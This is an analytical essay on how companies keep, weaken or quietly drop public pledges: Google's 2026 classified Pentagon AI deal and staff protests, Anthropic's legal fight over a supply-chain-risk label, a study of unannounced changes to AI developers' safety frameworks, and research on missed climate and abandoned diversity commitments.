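Turner's essay is the most detailed account of how staff tried to prevent the deal, but it comes from one angry participant. He organised a petition of about 250 signatures asking Dean to oppose the deal. He also wrote a 25-page proposal for a review body, chosen by the chief scientist, to advise on government contracts. Google's leaders could overrule the body, but AI staff would learn of this in a yearly report. They could abolish it only after giving notice and disclosing its unresolved complaints.

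The body would therefore have had little power to stop anything. Its main effect would have been to make a quiet retreat harder for Google, which may matter more than a penalty when a company expects nobody to notice. Turner says Hassabis passed the proposal to two senior policy people, who never evaluated it.

Other sources confirm the main public events. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* describes the same terms and a staff letter against classified work. In August 2026, Axios reported in *Google's AI leadership shuffle* that multiple employees had publicly said they resigned over the deal. The private events, such as managers' assurances that Google wouldn't sign, come only from Turner's account.

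René Mayrhofer, a director in Android security, also left. Business Today's *Management has lost its moral compass* (2026) quotes a farewell note in which he called his departure "unavoidable" after the deal. He had other complaints, including that Google had quietly given up its goal of becoming carbon-neutral because of the energy its AI models use. Google Research's *Rene Mayrhofer* describes him as the former head of the Android security team and later an adviser, so he may not have been running the team when he resigned.

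Dean left in August 2026 to found a company with three senior colleagues. Turner praised him for honouring his 2018 pledge but acknowledged that no public information links his departure to the Pentagon deal.

### Why staff protest worked once

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What staff opposed | One known project | All classified military work |
| Signatures on the main letter | More than 4,600 | More than 600 |
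| Resignations | At least 13 | Several |
| Google's weapons ban | Didn't exist until after the protest | Deleted the year before |
| Result | Google let the contract end | Google signed the deal |

The 2026 letter had far fewer signatures, though more than 20 directors and vice presidents signed it. The drop probably wasn't decisive, because giving in to employees had become much riskier for Google. In 2018 it could let one contract run out, but in 2026 the Pentagon wanted the same terms from every supplier and had just punished the one that refused. Turner had warned managers that Google's many government contracts and its antitrust cases made it likely to give way to the government.

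In 2018 staff could also object to a specific use of AI, Project Maven, whereas under the new deal they could object only to what the military might do. Because the work is classified, they may not learn of a similar project in time to protest. They also couldn't accuse Google of breaking its own rules, because it had dropped the relevant one. The letter, quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, argues that rejecting classified work is "the only way to guarantee" that Google isn't associated with serious harm.

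Rivals also mattered, because OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to supply models for classified use, so a refusal by Google would not have deprived the Pentagon of AI. Google's managers seemed more confident too. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, said that managers responded to concerns by encouraging staff to trust them. Hassabis reportedly told staff that he was comfortable with the company's position.

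Google faced months of argument in 2018, but The Next Web reports that the 2026 letter came out only hours before news of the deal.

Turner had foreseen that a mass protest would fail, and thought Google would ignore a hundred resignations from ordinary engineers but not the loss of a few people it could hardly replace. But such a group is fragile, because each member doubts whether the others will leave, and the company can offer some of them a large bonus to stay.

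If management would back down only when five key people all held firm, and each independently had an 80% chance of doing so, the chance of success would be about 33% (0.8⁵). If one person were important enough to succeed alone, it would be 80%. Turner therefore concentrated on Dean, who had signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic.

Turner infers from the deal's lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to resign. This inference is weak because the Pentagon had just blacklisted a company for insisting on such limits, so Google might have got none even if Dean had made that threat. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused the terms he proposed, though he thinks Google could then have turned down the deal.

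Some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google in March 2026 because it had dropped Maven after the 2018 staff protest, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes. The signatures of Google researchers on the brief for Anthropic added to their concern. Such concerns give management a reason to show customers that staff no longer decide which contracts the company keeps, so a successful protest can make later ones harder.

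### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's position is that suppliers shouldn't decide how it may use what it buys. The argument is that voters elect the president and Congress, and Congress passes the laws that bind the military, while a company's conditions add limits that nobody voted for. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a post on a conservative legal blog, Eastman (2026) makes the practical argument that the military need not depend on an AI supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

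This argument is serious because, if every supplier had its own rules, a commander would have to know which company made each piece of software before using it. People who like Anthropic's limits also might not like another company's.

But "lawful" can cover a wide range of uses. Turner points out that legislators did not write surveillance laws with AI in mind, so the government may legally be able to use AI to profile people on a scale that was impractical before. If Congress hasn't considered a use, it is odd to say that elected officials have approved it.

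Anthropic's limits were conditions of sale, so they didn't overrule the government. The Pentagon could reject them by buying from someone else, as Amodei had offered to help it do. The democratic argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to end the contract, but it doesn't by itself justify labelling the company a security risk. Courts have disagreed about whether anything else justified the label.

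The Pentagon made two designations under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one of them was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Turner quotes the judge, Rita Lin, calling the Pentagon's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

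The other designation relied on a 2018 law on security in government purchasing. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its information systems was a national security risk. According to the law firm, the judges agreed that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was part of that risk.

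By this reasoning, any company that can update its model after selling it might pose a similar risk, whatever it has promised. But the Pentagon had singled out the company that refused its terms, which makes the security argument look like a pretext. Still, a supplier that has openly objected to some uses might be more likely than others to interfere with them.

### What Anthropic paid and what it gained

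Anthropic lost its Pentagon work, and contractors may not build Claude into the department's systems. Salcedo (2026) reported in *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* that the Pentagon was adding new Gemini models to its AI portal while it moved to replace Anthropic. Anthropic also had to litigate in two courts. The effect on its other customers is harder to establish.

In return, Anthropic got support that companies seldom get from competitors. Researchers at Google and OpenAI signed the brief in its favour, and Microsoft filed one of its own. Anthropic also showed that it would lose money to keep a promise, when many of its supporters were angry that it had abandoned its pause. Turner, who never worked there, cites it as the one company where ethics won.

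Anthropic may have kept these limits but not the pause for several reasons. Losing a customer would do limited damage, whereas Anthropic believed that pausing alone could lose it its place among the leading developers. The two limits were also specific and already written into contracts, and the Pentagon was publicly demanding their removal, so Anthropic couldn't have dropped them unnoticed.

The refusal probably protected fewer people than Anthropic hoped, because its rivals supplied models on looser terms. Turner thinks that if Google had shown some independence earlier, it might have formed a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic. He admits that the Pentagon could still have turned to xAI, but it would have had less choice.

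On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that the Pentagon did not give the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. That day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

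If the ruling survives, a supplier that refuses the Pentagon's terms on ethical grounds risks losing business with other defence contractors as well as with the Pentagon. Companies would then have good reason to hesitate before publishing any limits on military use.

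## How the wording is changed and who notices

The Pentagon publicly demanded that Anthropic give up its two limits, so the public could see that it kept them. Companies usually revise their promises by publishing a new version of a document, which far fewer people see. Frontier safety frameworks are long and technical, so a reader who wants to know what has changed must either compare two versions line by line or rely on the company's own account.

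### Six ways to weaken a text

The simplest way to change a policy is to delete a commitment. Before 2026, Anthropic promised in its policy to keep a list of capabilities that could pose serious risks but didn't yet have a threshold. According to Zhu, version 3.0 dropped this commitment, and Anthropic's account of the revision didn't mention the removal. Most of the examples here come from Zhu's study of safety frameworks.

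A company can also keep a sentence but weaken its verb, so that not acting no longer breaks its word. Google DeepMind wrote in early 2025 that its safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" through testing and new analysis of threats. In the next version, that September, it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". xAI did this more widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared xAI's February 2025 draft with the version it published in August. In the draft, xAI committed to having outside specialists test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In the August version, it said only that it "may" notify law enforcement and that it "may" show vetted outsiders unredacted copies of its publications.

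Removing a number makes a threshold harder to check. DeepMind's old threshold for AI that speeds up AI research was progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". DeepMind told readers that it had "sharpened" its definitions, but the new threshold refers to "historical rates". The doubling was only an example, but the dates fixed a baseline, and DeepMind can now choose its own.

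xAI's framework shows why outsiders want numbers. In August 2025, xAI set a rule that it would deploy a model only if the model lied less than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI replied that the rule didn't apply to a coding model, but at least anyone could see that there was something to explain. In June 2026 it replaced the rule with a general statement that it would judge whether each risk was acceptable. It published no account of the change.

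Companies often put new exceptions in footnotes. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it added a footnote under which models it adapts or compresses from an existing model below its "High" risk threshold would ordinarily need no additional safety measures, although adapting a model can give it new abilities. OpenAI left this footnote out of its twelve-item changelog. It did list a new clause about rivals' releases, which Fortune (2025) reported the next day.

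A commitment can also move to another document. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy included plans for sample audits of its security controls and periodic independent tests by renowned specialists. Version 3.0 omits these plans. The closest surviving text is only a statement that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed", in the Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic wrote to satisfy California's AI law. Gallagher describes that framework as much thinner than the policy, yet only the framework has legal force. Anthropic did announce that it was moving other commitments into its industry-wide recommendations.

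Finally, a company can replace a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements. Nearly all were harmless corrections to spelling or layout, but Meta's changed the substance of its framework. In February 2025 Meta published version 1.1, which covered models that match or exceed the most capable ones available. By late March it had replaced this with a different file, also called version 1.1, so two people quoting that version could be quoting different promises. Meta had deleted "match or", which removed models that only equalled the best from the framework's coverage. It had also reworded the condition under which it would refuse to release a model.

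### Counting the changes a company leaves out

Zhu wanted to know how much of this a reader could learn from the companies themselves. Zhu searched for every public version of twelve developers' frameworks and found 43 files, some of them in the Internet Archive. Seven of the developers had revised their frameworks at least once. Zhu traced twelve of these revisions commitment by commitment, which produced 710 entries.

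In this study, a commitment is any statement of what the company will, should or may do. Each commitment in the old version is unchanged, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved elsewhere. Commitments in the new version with no counterpart in the old one count as additions. Zhu ranked verbs by strength, with "will" and "must" above "aim to", and "aim to" above "may". If an edit made a commitment stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weaker.

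For each material change, Zhu then asked what someone who had read only the company's account would know. If they would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction, the change was announced. If they would know only that something had happened to that commitment or to its general type, it was partly announced. Otherwise it was silent. This gives two measures:

strict rate = (partly announced + silent) / all material changes

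lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to 3.0 is the largest revision in the study, with 86 material changes. Anthropic announced 28 of them, including the end of its unilateral pause. It partly announced another 31. For example, the old policy required a full assessment when a model became much more capable or after six months of further refinement. Anthropic told readers that it would now publish Risk Reports every three to six months, but not that it had dropped the old trigger. It did not announce the other 27 changes, which include deleting the list of capabilities and moving the security audits. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is 67% (58 of 86), and the lenient rate is 31% (27 of 86).

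Anthropic's account came to more than 14,000 words, and Stelling and colleagues cited it as evidence that companies can revise their frameworks more openly. They praised Anthropic for explaining why it made the change, while Zhu measured whether it listed what it had changed, which a long explanation can easily fail to do.

### What the count shows

The table lists the eight revisions for which the company published some account, in roughly chronological order. "Weakened" includes commitments that the company removed or moved elsewhere.

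| Revision | Material changes | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (2024) | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 (2025) | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
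| Meta 1.1 to 2 (2026) | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (2026) | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 (2026) | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 187 | 54 | 151 | 64% | 30% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them, so Zhu left their 88 material changes out of both rates. Counting them as unannounced would raise the strict rate from 64% to 71%.

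Across all twelve revisions, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or moved one. The share falls to 70% without the edits that weakened a commitment in some ways and strengthened it in others. The companies also added 173 new commitments, including 57 in a single Meta revision, so these shares don't show whether the documents became weaker overall.

Under the strict standard, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, companies failed to announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the figures were 33% and 30%, so companies were about as likely to leave out a strengthening altogether as a weakening. The gap under the strict standard comes mostly from partial announcements, which made up 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings. Microsoft, for instance, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework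 every six months and changed this to every twelve. Its changelog entry was "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which a reader could easily have taken to mean that the discussions would become more frequent.

Longer accounts of a revision didn't leave out much less than shorter ones. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to leave out a smaller share of the changes, but eight revisions are too few to be sure of that.

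California's law, which requires large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, took effect on 1 January 2026. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it, and the lenient rate rose from 23% to 35%. Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later group, so these increases don't show that the law made companies less open. Only Anthropic and DeepMind have revisions on both sides of the date. Anthropic's strict rate rose from 56% to 67%, while DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. There is no sign yet of a general improvement.

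### How far to trust the figures

Versions of Claude, a language model made by one of the companies in the study, did the first round of coding and all the later checks on it. Zhu, the only human coder, read 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the rest after a spot check of 45 turned up one error. Zhu had written the coding rules and knew the hypothesis.

The models agreed well on whether a change was material and on its direction, but much less on whether a company had announced it. When two further Claude models coded a sample, agreement on that question fell below the usual minimum for drawing tentative conclusions, although their strict rates for the sample were only a few points lower than Zhu's.

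The lenient rate deserves particular caution because it fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu rechecked the entries on which the models disagreed and reclassified many silent changes as partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Some of the judgements are very close. Anthropic's old policy promised to delete a model's weights, the files that make it work, in some circumstances. Zhu first classified the removal of this promise as partly announced, and later as announced, because Anthropic had told readers in general terms that it was making its unilateral commitments more realistic. A stricter reader could reasonably disagree with the later classification.

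The strict rate also depends on the unit of counting, and drops to 49% if one announced change is enough for a whole section of a framework to count as announced. No comparable figure exists for other industries, so nobody knows whether two thirds is unusually high. It is fairly safe to conclude that a reader who relies on the companies' accounts misses a large part of what changed, though the exact share is much less certain.

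### Blind spots or window dressing

Zhu considers two explanations. The first comes from Diane Vaughan's work on the Challenger space shuttle disaster. In a specialised organisation, no one sees all the small departures from the rules. The people who write a changelog record the changes they meant to make, theme by theme, and overlook individual commitments that also changed. The second comes from sociologists who study organisations that present themselves differently from how they behave. Such an organisation would advertise its new safeguards and say less about the rules it had loosened.

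Blind spots alone don't explain why companies would be quieter about weakenings than about strengthenings, so Zhu thinks the 70% and 52% figures fit window dressing better. The best example is DeepMind, which announced version 3.0 in a post titled "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework" but did not fully announce any of the 17 weakenings.

The evidence is thinner than the overall figures suggest. The gap appears only under the strict standard, and some revisions contain very few strengthenings (OpenAI's has two). Changes within a revision are not independent, since the same people wrote the account of all of them. Weakenings were less visible than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, which does count for something. If direction made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would occur about 3.5% of the time. But in Anthropic's version 3.0 the gap was only two percentage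 points.

Companies also announced some changes that a firm intent on hiding things would have left out. Meta wrote in its changelog that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Companies most often left out changes to governance, such as who reviews what. The strict omission rate was 78% for these changes and 53% for changes to what a company must do after a bad test result. Zhu draws no conclusion from these differences, but they look more like oversight of routine details than an attempt to hide embarrassing changes. However, a company could also announce a change because everyone would notice it anyway, so it loses little by doing so.

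Blind spots probably explain most of the omissions, and a natural wish to look good explains the tilt. Zhu stresses that the study measures what companies disclosed and can't show what they intended. Even the tilt could be innocent, since changelog writers may just be proud of the new safeguards they worked on.

### Outsiders who compare versions

Outsiders can still discover an unannounced change if they check. Stelling and colleagues noticed that DeepMind had dropped a number and xAI had weakened its verbs because both companies revised their frameworks while the researchers were scoring them. They also found that DeepMind had replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and had allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds beyond competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. They cautioned that a company may simplify its public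 text while improving its practice, or may have learned that its old rule was a poor one. Without a record of what changed and why, outsiders can't easily distinguish these cases from a retreat.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit organisation, continuously watches for edits. Its Watchtower lists changes to AI companies' policies and cases where it believes companies have broken them. In March 2025 the group noticed that Anthropic had taken down a page of safety commitments that it and other companies had made to the Biden administration in 2023. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark then said that the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Until somebody asked, readers could not tell whether Anthropic had dropped the commitments or just tidied its website.

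Software can detect changes in wording. Open Terms Archive has checked 56 documents from 12 generative AI services for changes twice a day since 11 November 2025, and the University of Bremen keeps a long-term archive that draws on this data. Open Terms Archive tracks companies' rules for using their products, the type of document from which OpenAI deleted its ban on military use nearly two years earlier. If this tracking had been running then, it would probably have recorded the deletion within a day, but someone would still have had to read the record and see that it mattered.

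Journalists tend to look for changes when a company releases a new model. In May 2025, as Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that a promise from 2023 had disappeared. Anthropic had said it would define its ASL-4 safeguards by the time it had a model that needed ASL-3, but it now had a model under ASL-3 protections and no full definition of ASL-4 in its policy. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Obsolete later amended the article because Anthropic had disclosed the change in a comparison document linked from its website. The reporter had at first missed the disclosure, despite looking specifically for broken promises.

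### What a marked-up comparison would fix

Obsolete missed a redline, a copy of the new version in which software has marked every insertion and deletion, including dropped sentences, weaker verbs, removed numbers and new exceptions. Nobody has to remember what they changed or decide what is worth mentioning, so changes can't be left out by oversight or to make the revision look better.

Anthropic is the only developer in Zhu's study that publishes redlines, and it has done so for five of its eight revisions. Zhu tested one of them, the move from version 3.0 to 3.1. Anthropic described this revision as two minor updates that did not significantly change the substance, plus edits for style and clarity. Zhu found five material changes among 61 commitments, four of which weakened a commitment. The redline marked all five. By the study's strict standard, a reader relying only on Anthropic's prose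 accounts would have missed two, including a change to which internal models a Risk Report must cover. This is a single small revision, but a complete list of edits is unlikely to reveal less than a summary.

A redline doesn't show which edits matter. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude more insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. About a week later it announced that it had put ASL-3 protections in place. It published a redline and called the change a "minor revision", but readers had to work out for themselves that Anthropic had made its standard easier to meet just before it needed to meet it. When a company rewrites a whole document, a redline marks nearly everything and becomes hard to use. This may be why Anthropic didn't publish one for version 3.0, the revision readers most needed help with.

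Zhu therefore proposes that companies list each material change and whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. The list would also have to include moves between documents, because a redline of one document shows what was removed but not where it went. Compiling it would be a modest amount of work for a company that already knows what it meant to change.

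Outsiders can identify wording changes themselves if they have both versions of a document. Anthropic keeps its old safety policies online but has withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance framework. The framework's changelog is still online, but outsiders can't check it against those versions.

Comparing versions of a text won't show when a company has kept the wording but changed how it interprets it. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for hacking ability. Under OpenAI's framework, that rating seemed to require safeguards against the model acting against its users' or developers' intentions. OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, an ability it had no reliable way to test. Gallagher reports that two outside critics did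 not find the wording ambiguous. No independent party was responsible for settling the question before the release.

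## What missed and abandoned pledges cost companies

Zhu could count the changes in AI developers' frameworks because the companies had published more than one version. A company can drop a climate target without publishing a revision, by no longer reporting on it. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (2025), Jiang, Kim and Lu measured how often this happened among 1,041 companies whose emissions targets ended in 2020. They also found very few signs that the companies that missed their targets faced consequences.

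### Targets that went missing

All the companies had reported their targets to CDP, a nonprofit that surveys companies about their emissions every year. Jiang and colleagues included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered over 80% of the relevant emissions. These targets promised an average cut of about 24%.

They counted a target as met if the company reported reaching it, as failed if the company was still reporting on it in the 2021 questionnaire but had fallen short, and as disappeared if the company stopped mentioning it before then without having reached it. For example, a company might announce a target in 2016, report its progress for two years and omit it from 2019 on. They excluded companies that stopped answering CDP altogether, because an outside business event probably explained their silence.

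By this method, 633 companies (60.8%) met their targets, 88 (8.5%) failed, and 320 (30.7%) had targets that disappeared. The last figure is probably too low, because a company with several targets went into that group only if it had neither met nor missed any of them. A company that met an easy target and dropped a hard one was counted as a success.

Some companies had decent reasons to drop a target. The airline Finnair said in 2017 that it would cut its carbon intensity by about 17% between 2013 and 2020. Its financial statements for 2020 didn't mention the target, but by then it had promised to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability*. The new targets were more ambitious, and it would be years before anyone could check whether Finnair had met them.

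Companies often kept reporting their emissions after they stopped mentioning a target, so Jiang and colleagues could work out whether some of the dropped targets would have been met. Among companies with absolute targets, which set an amount of emissions rather than a rate, 63.2% would have missed them. That figure is based on only 117 companies, Columbia News Service reports. If the same share applied to all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 290 of the 1,041 companies (28%) fell short, and fewer than a third of those reported it. The pandemic doesn't explain many of the disappearances, since only 15% happened in 2020.

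Shirley Lu, one of the researchers, told Columbia News Service that the team's data agreement with CDP prevents it from naming the companies whose targets disappeared.

The record varied by industry:

| Industry | Companies | Met | Failed | Disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 59 | 71% | 5% | 24% |
| Financials | 127 | 71% | 5% | 24% |
| Information technology | 102 | 67% | 8% | 25% |
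| Utilities | 51 | 61% | 4% | 35% |
| Industrials | 202 | 58% | 10% | 32% |
| Energy | 28 | 54% | 7% | 39% |
| Materials | 121 | 51% | 14% | 35% |

Health care had the best record, narrowly ahead of finance, but companies in both industries emit little compared with oil companies or steelmakers, so their targets were probably easier to meet. Energy had the highest share of vanished targets, at 39%, but that was only 11 of the 28 energy companies in the sample.

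In countries that require companies to disclose environmental information, 34% of companies had a target disappear, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to let a target disappear than to miss it. That would fit the earlier point that a penalty for honest failure gives a company a reason to drop its pledge early. They also suggest that companies in countries without such rules may be reporting successes of poorer quality. Targets disappeared less often at companies whose emissions had received more press coverage.

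### What happened to the companies that failed

Journalists covered three of the 88 failures and none of the 320 disappearances. Twelve companies issued press releases about the results of their targets, and all twelve had met them. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the companies that missed their targets. Only 26 acknowledged the failure, and 16 of those used plain words such as "missed".

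The researchers used an event study to test whether the stock market reacted. An event study measures the abnormal return, which is the difference between how a share price moved over a few days and how it would normally have moved, given the rest of the market. They looked at the days around CDP's release of the results to investors, the failing companies' sustainability reports and any press coverage, and found no significant abnormal return for any of these events.

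The study tested for slower reactions by comparing changes at companies that missed their pledges with changes at those that met them. Missing a pledge brought no significant increase in environmental shareholder proposals, no worse media sentiment and no lower environmental ratings.

A sample of 88 could be too small to detect a modest penalty, so the study doesn't prove that companies faced none for failing. But Jiang and colleagues did find that the long-term measure of media sentiment and the ratings from two agencies improved significantly when companies announced these targets. Companies lost no measurable amount of the credit they got for these promises when they failed to keep them. The promises also got more press coverage, with reports on 89 companies' announcements but only 51 companies' results.

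Jiang and colleagues considered innocent explanations for the lack of a penalty. Investors might have reacted to earlier progress reports, forgiven companies that had aimed high, or excused everyone because of Covid-19. Emissions might also matter too little in some industries for anyone to react. None of these explained the result. The one exception was that MSCI, a rating agency, gave significantly lower environmental scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets.

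### The companies that admitted it

The press covered failures at only three companies, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear, and all three had acknowledged them in their own reports. Headlines mentioned the failures at FedEx and Kraft Heinz. From the day before the article to ten days after it, Kraft Heinz's shares had an abnormal return of about −5.8% and FedEx's about −4.2%. Both companies received environmental shareholder proposals the next year.

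Two companies are too few to establish that the headlines moved the shares, and other news can affect a share price over that many days. Still, the pattern worried Jiang and colleagues, who warn that people may punish companies that admit failure more than those that hide it. FedEx's frankness also benefited others, because trade journalists wrote about the shortage of sustainable aviation fuel after the company explained it.

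Lu, Kim and Jiang, in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, suggest that companies could announce the results of their targets on set dates, as they do with earnings. If all companies had to do this, admitting a missed target would no longer single one out, and a company that reported nothing would stand out.

Naming a company doesn't reliably bring it back to its pledge, however. According to Reccessary's *Investigation finds SBTi no longer leading choice*, only 7% of the companies that the Science Based Targets initiative removed from its register in 2024 had won its approval for their targets about a year later, although some had moved to other standards and others may still have been applying. Larcker, McClure and colleagues estimate in *The Limited Corporate Response to DEI Controversies* that firms facing public criticism over diversity raised the diversity of their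 hiring by only 0.8 percentage points, mainly in junior jobs.

### Investors and open departures

Most companies in the 2020 sample never announced that they were abandoning their pledges, so they provide little evidence about open reversals. Banks are a better test. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, launched in April 2021, promised to align their lending with net zero emissions by 2050, and many left between December 2024 and August 2025.

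*The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance* (Yildirim and Vanwalleghem, 2026) found that founding members' shares fell by 2% on average when they joined. Share prices did not change significantly when later members joined or when banks left. If investors had still thought the net-zero pledge lowered a bank's value by 2%, shares should have recovered when banks left. Yildirim and Vanwalleghem conclude that investors had stopped believing the pledge as the alliance loosened its rules. Investors may also have expected the departures, in which case prices would have moved earlier.

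Hartanto and colleagues (2026) studied 102 listed banks and also found no average effect for those that left the alliance. But on several of the departure dates, the shares of banks that stayed fell. American banks that left did better than other leavers, which fits the political pressure on them at the time. So when several companies share a pledge, those that keep it can bear some of the cost when others retract it. GSK had a similar experience without belonging to any alliance.

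Researchers disagree about whether investors reward climate pledges, so it is unclear whether companies have a share-price gain to lose by abandoning them. *The Impact of Voluntary Carbon Goal Announcements on Stock Returns* examined 188 announcements by American companies between 2018 and 2024 and found an average abnormal return of 0.65% over five days, worth about $490 million to a company of average size in the sample. Bauer, Huber and colleagues (2024) found that green pledges raised share prices persistently and that companies then cut their emissions. But Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction to announcements, and Ko, in *SBTi, Climate Pledges, and Share Prices*, found little evidence that joining the Science Based Targets initiative affected share prices.

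Sample size may explain some of the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues could test the market reaction to announcements at only 90 companies, and ordinary price movements can easily hide an effect of 0.65%. Even if that figure is right, it is a small loss for a company whose pledge has become expensive to keep.

### Customers and the diversity reversals

In January 2025 President Trump signed an order that pressed private companies to end their diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes. Some large companies publicly backed down while others kept their commitments. Hanna Folsz of Stanford and Jacob Grumbach of Berkeley compared the two groups across the S&P 500.

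Companies describe their DEI programmes so differently that it was hard to tell which companies had kept them. HR Dive reports that Folsz and Grumbach classified companies in four ways, using executives' statements, annual filings, shareholder votes and an outside database, and then compared abnormal returns and revenue. The conclusion was the same under every classification, and the average effect on revenue was 0.00, according to HRD's *Turns out, keeping DEI didn't cost companies a thing*. ESG Dive reports that the study, published in August 2026, described the share performance of companies that kept their programmes and those that didn't as "indistinguishable", though some of its analyses slightly favoured companies that had kept them.

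Folsz and Grumbach emphasise that keeping the commitments cost nothing, but the same figures imply that dropping them also cost nothing on average. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes markets will hold companies to their word. However, each company chose whether to keep its programmes. If those with the most supportive customers kept them and those with the most hostile customers dropped them, both groups could have avoided a loss that the opposite choice would have caused.

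The retailer Target may have misjudged its customers when it announced on Friday 24 January 2025 that it was cutting back its diversity programmes. Its store visits were 5% to 11.8% higher than a year earlier in the first four weeks of 2025, then 4%, 8.6% and 3.9% lower in the next three, according to Retail Brew (2025). Walmart, which had also cut back its programmes but faced a less organised boycott, lost visitors too, while Costco, which had refused to cut its own, gained them.

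Fortune (2025) reported in June that Target's transactions, online and in stores, had also fallen by 2.4% in its first quarter. Brian Cornell, then chief executive, attributed the poor quarter to weak consumer confidence, uncertainty over tariffs and the reaction to the January announcement. Outsiders cannot properly separate the effects of these factors. More than 150,000 people had signed up to a boycott led by churches during Lent, but Fortune (2025) had cautioned in May that there was no hard proof that the reversal was the main cause. Folsz and Grumbach found that some spending moved from Target to Costco, but that this produced no lasting difference in the two companies' share performance.

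Card payments show more precisely how customers react to controversy. In *Consuming Values*, Conway and Boxell (2026) used data from a payment company that covers about 20% of American consumption. They identified 116 times a firm took a controversial social stance and estimated what people would have spent there without it, based on the firm's past sales and on spending at thousands of other firms. To find out who agreed with each stance, they looked at more than 30 million cardholders' donations to political and charitable groups.

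In the month after a firm took a widely known stance, donors who agreed with it spent 19% more at the firm, and donors who disagreed spent 12% less. The gap narrowed but was still there a year later. A stance that a quarter of consumers had heard about raised total revenue by about 3% in the first month. After that, the average effect was no longer statistically significant.

These figures are for taking a stance, and abandoning one does not necessarily swap the two groups' reactions. Marketing researchers tested reversals in three experiments, summarised in ARF's *Fueling or Suppressing Brand Activism Backlash* (2025). Participants saw a brand face a backlash over a stance and then either retract it, acknowledge the controversy without backing down, reaffirm the stance or keep quiet. People who had supported the stance found the brand most hypocritical, and thought worst of it, when it retracted.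 Opponents cared much less about which response the brand chose.

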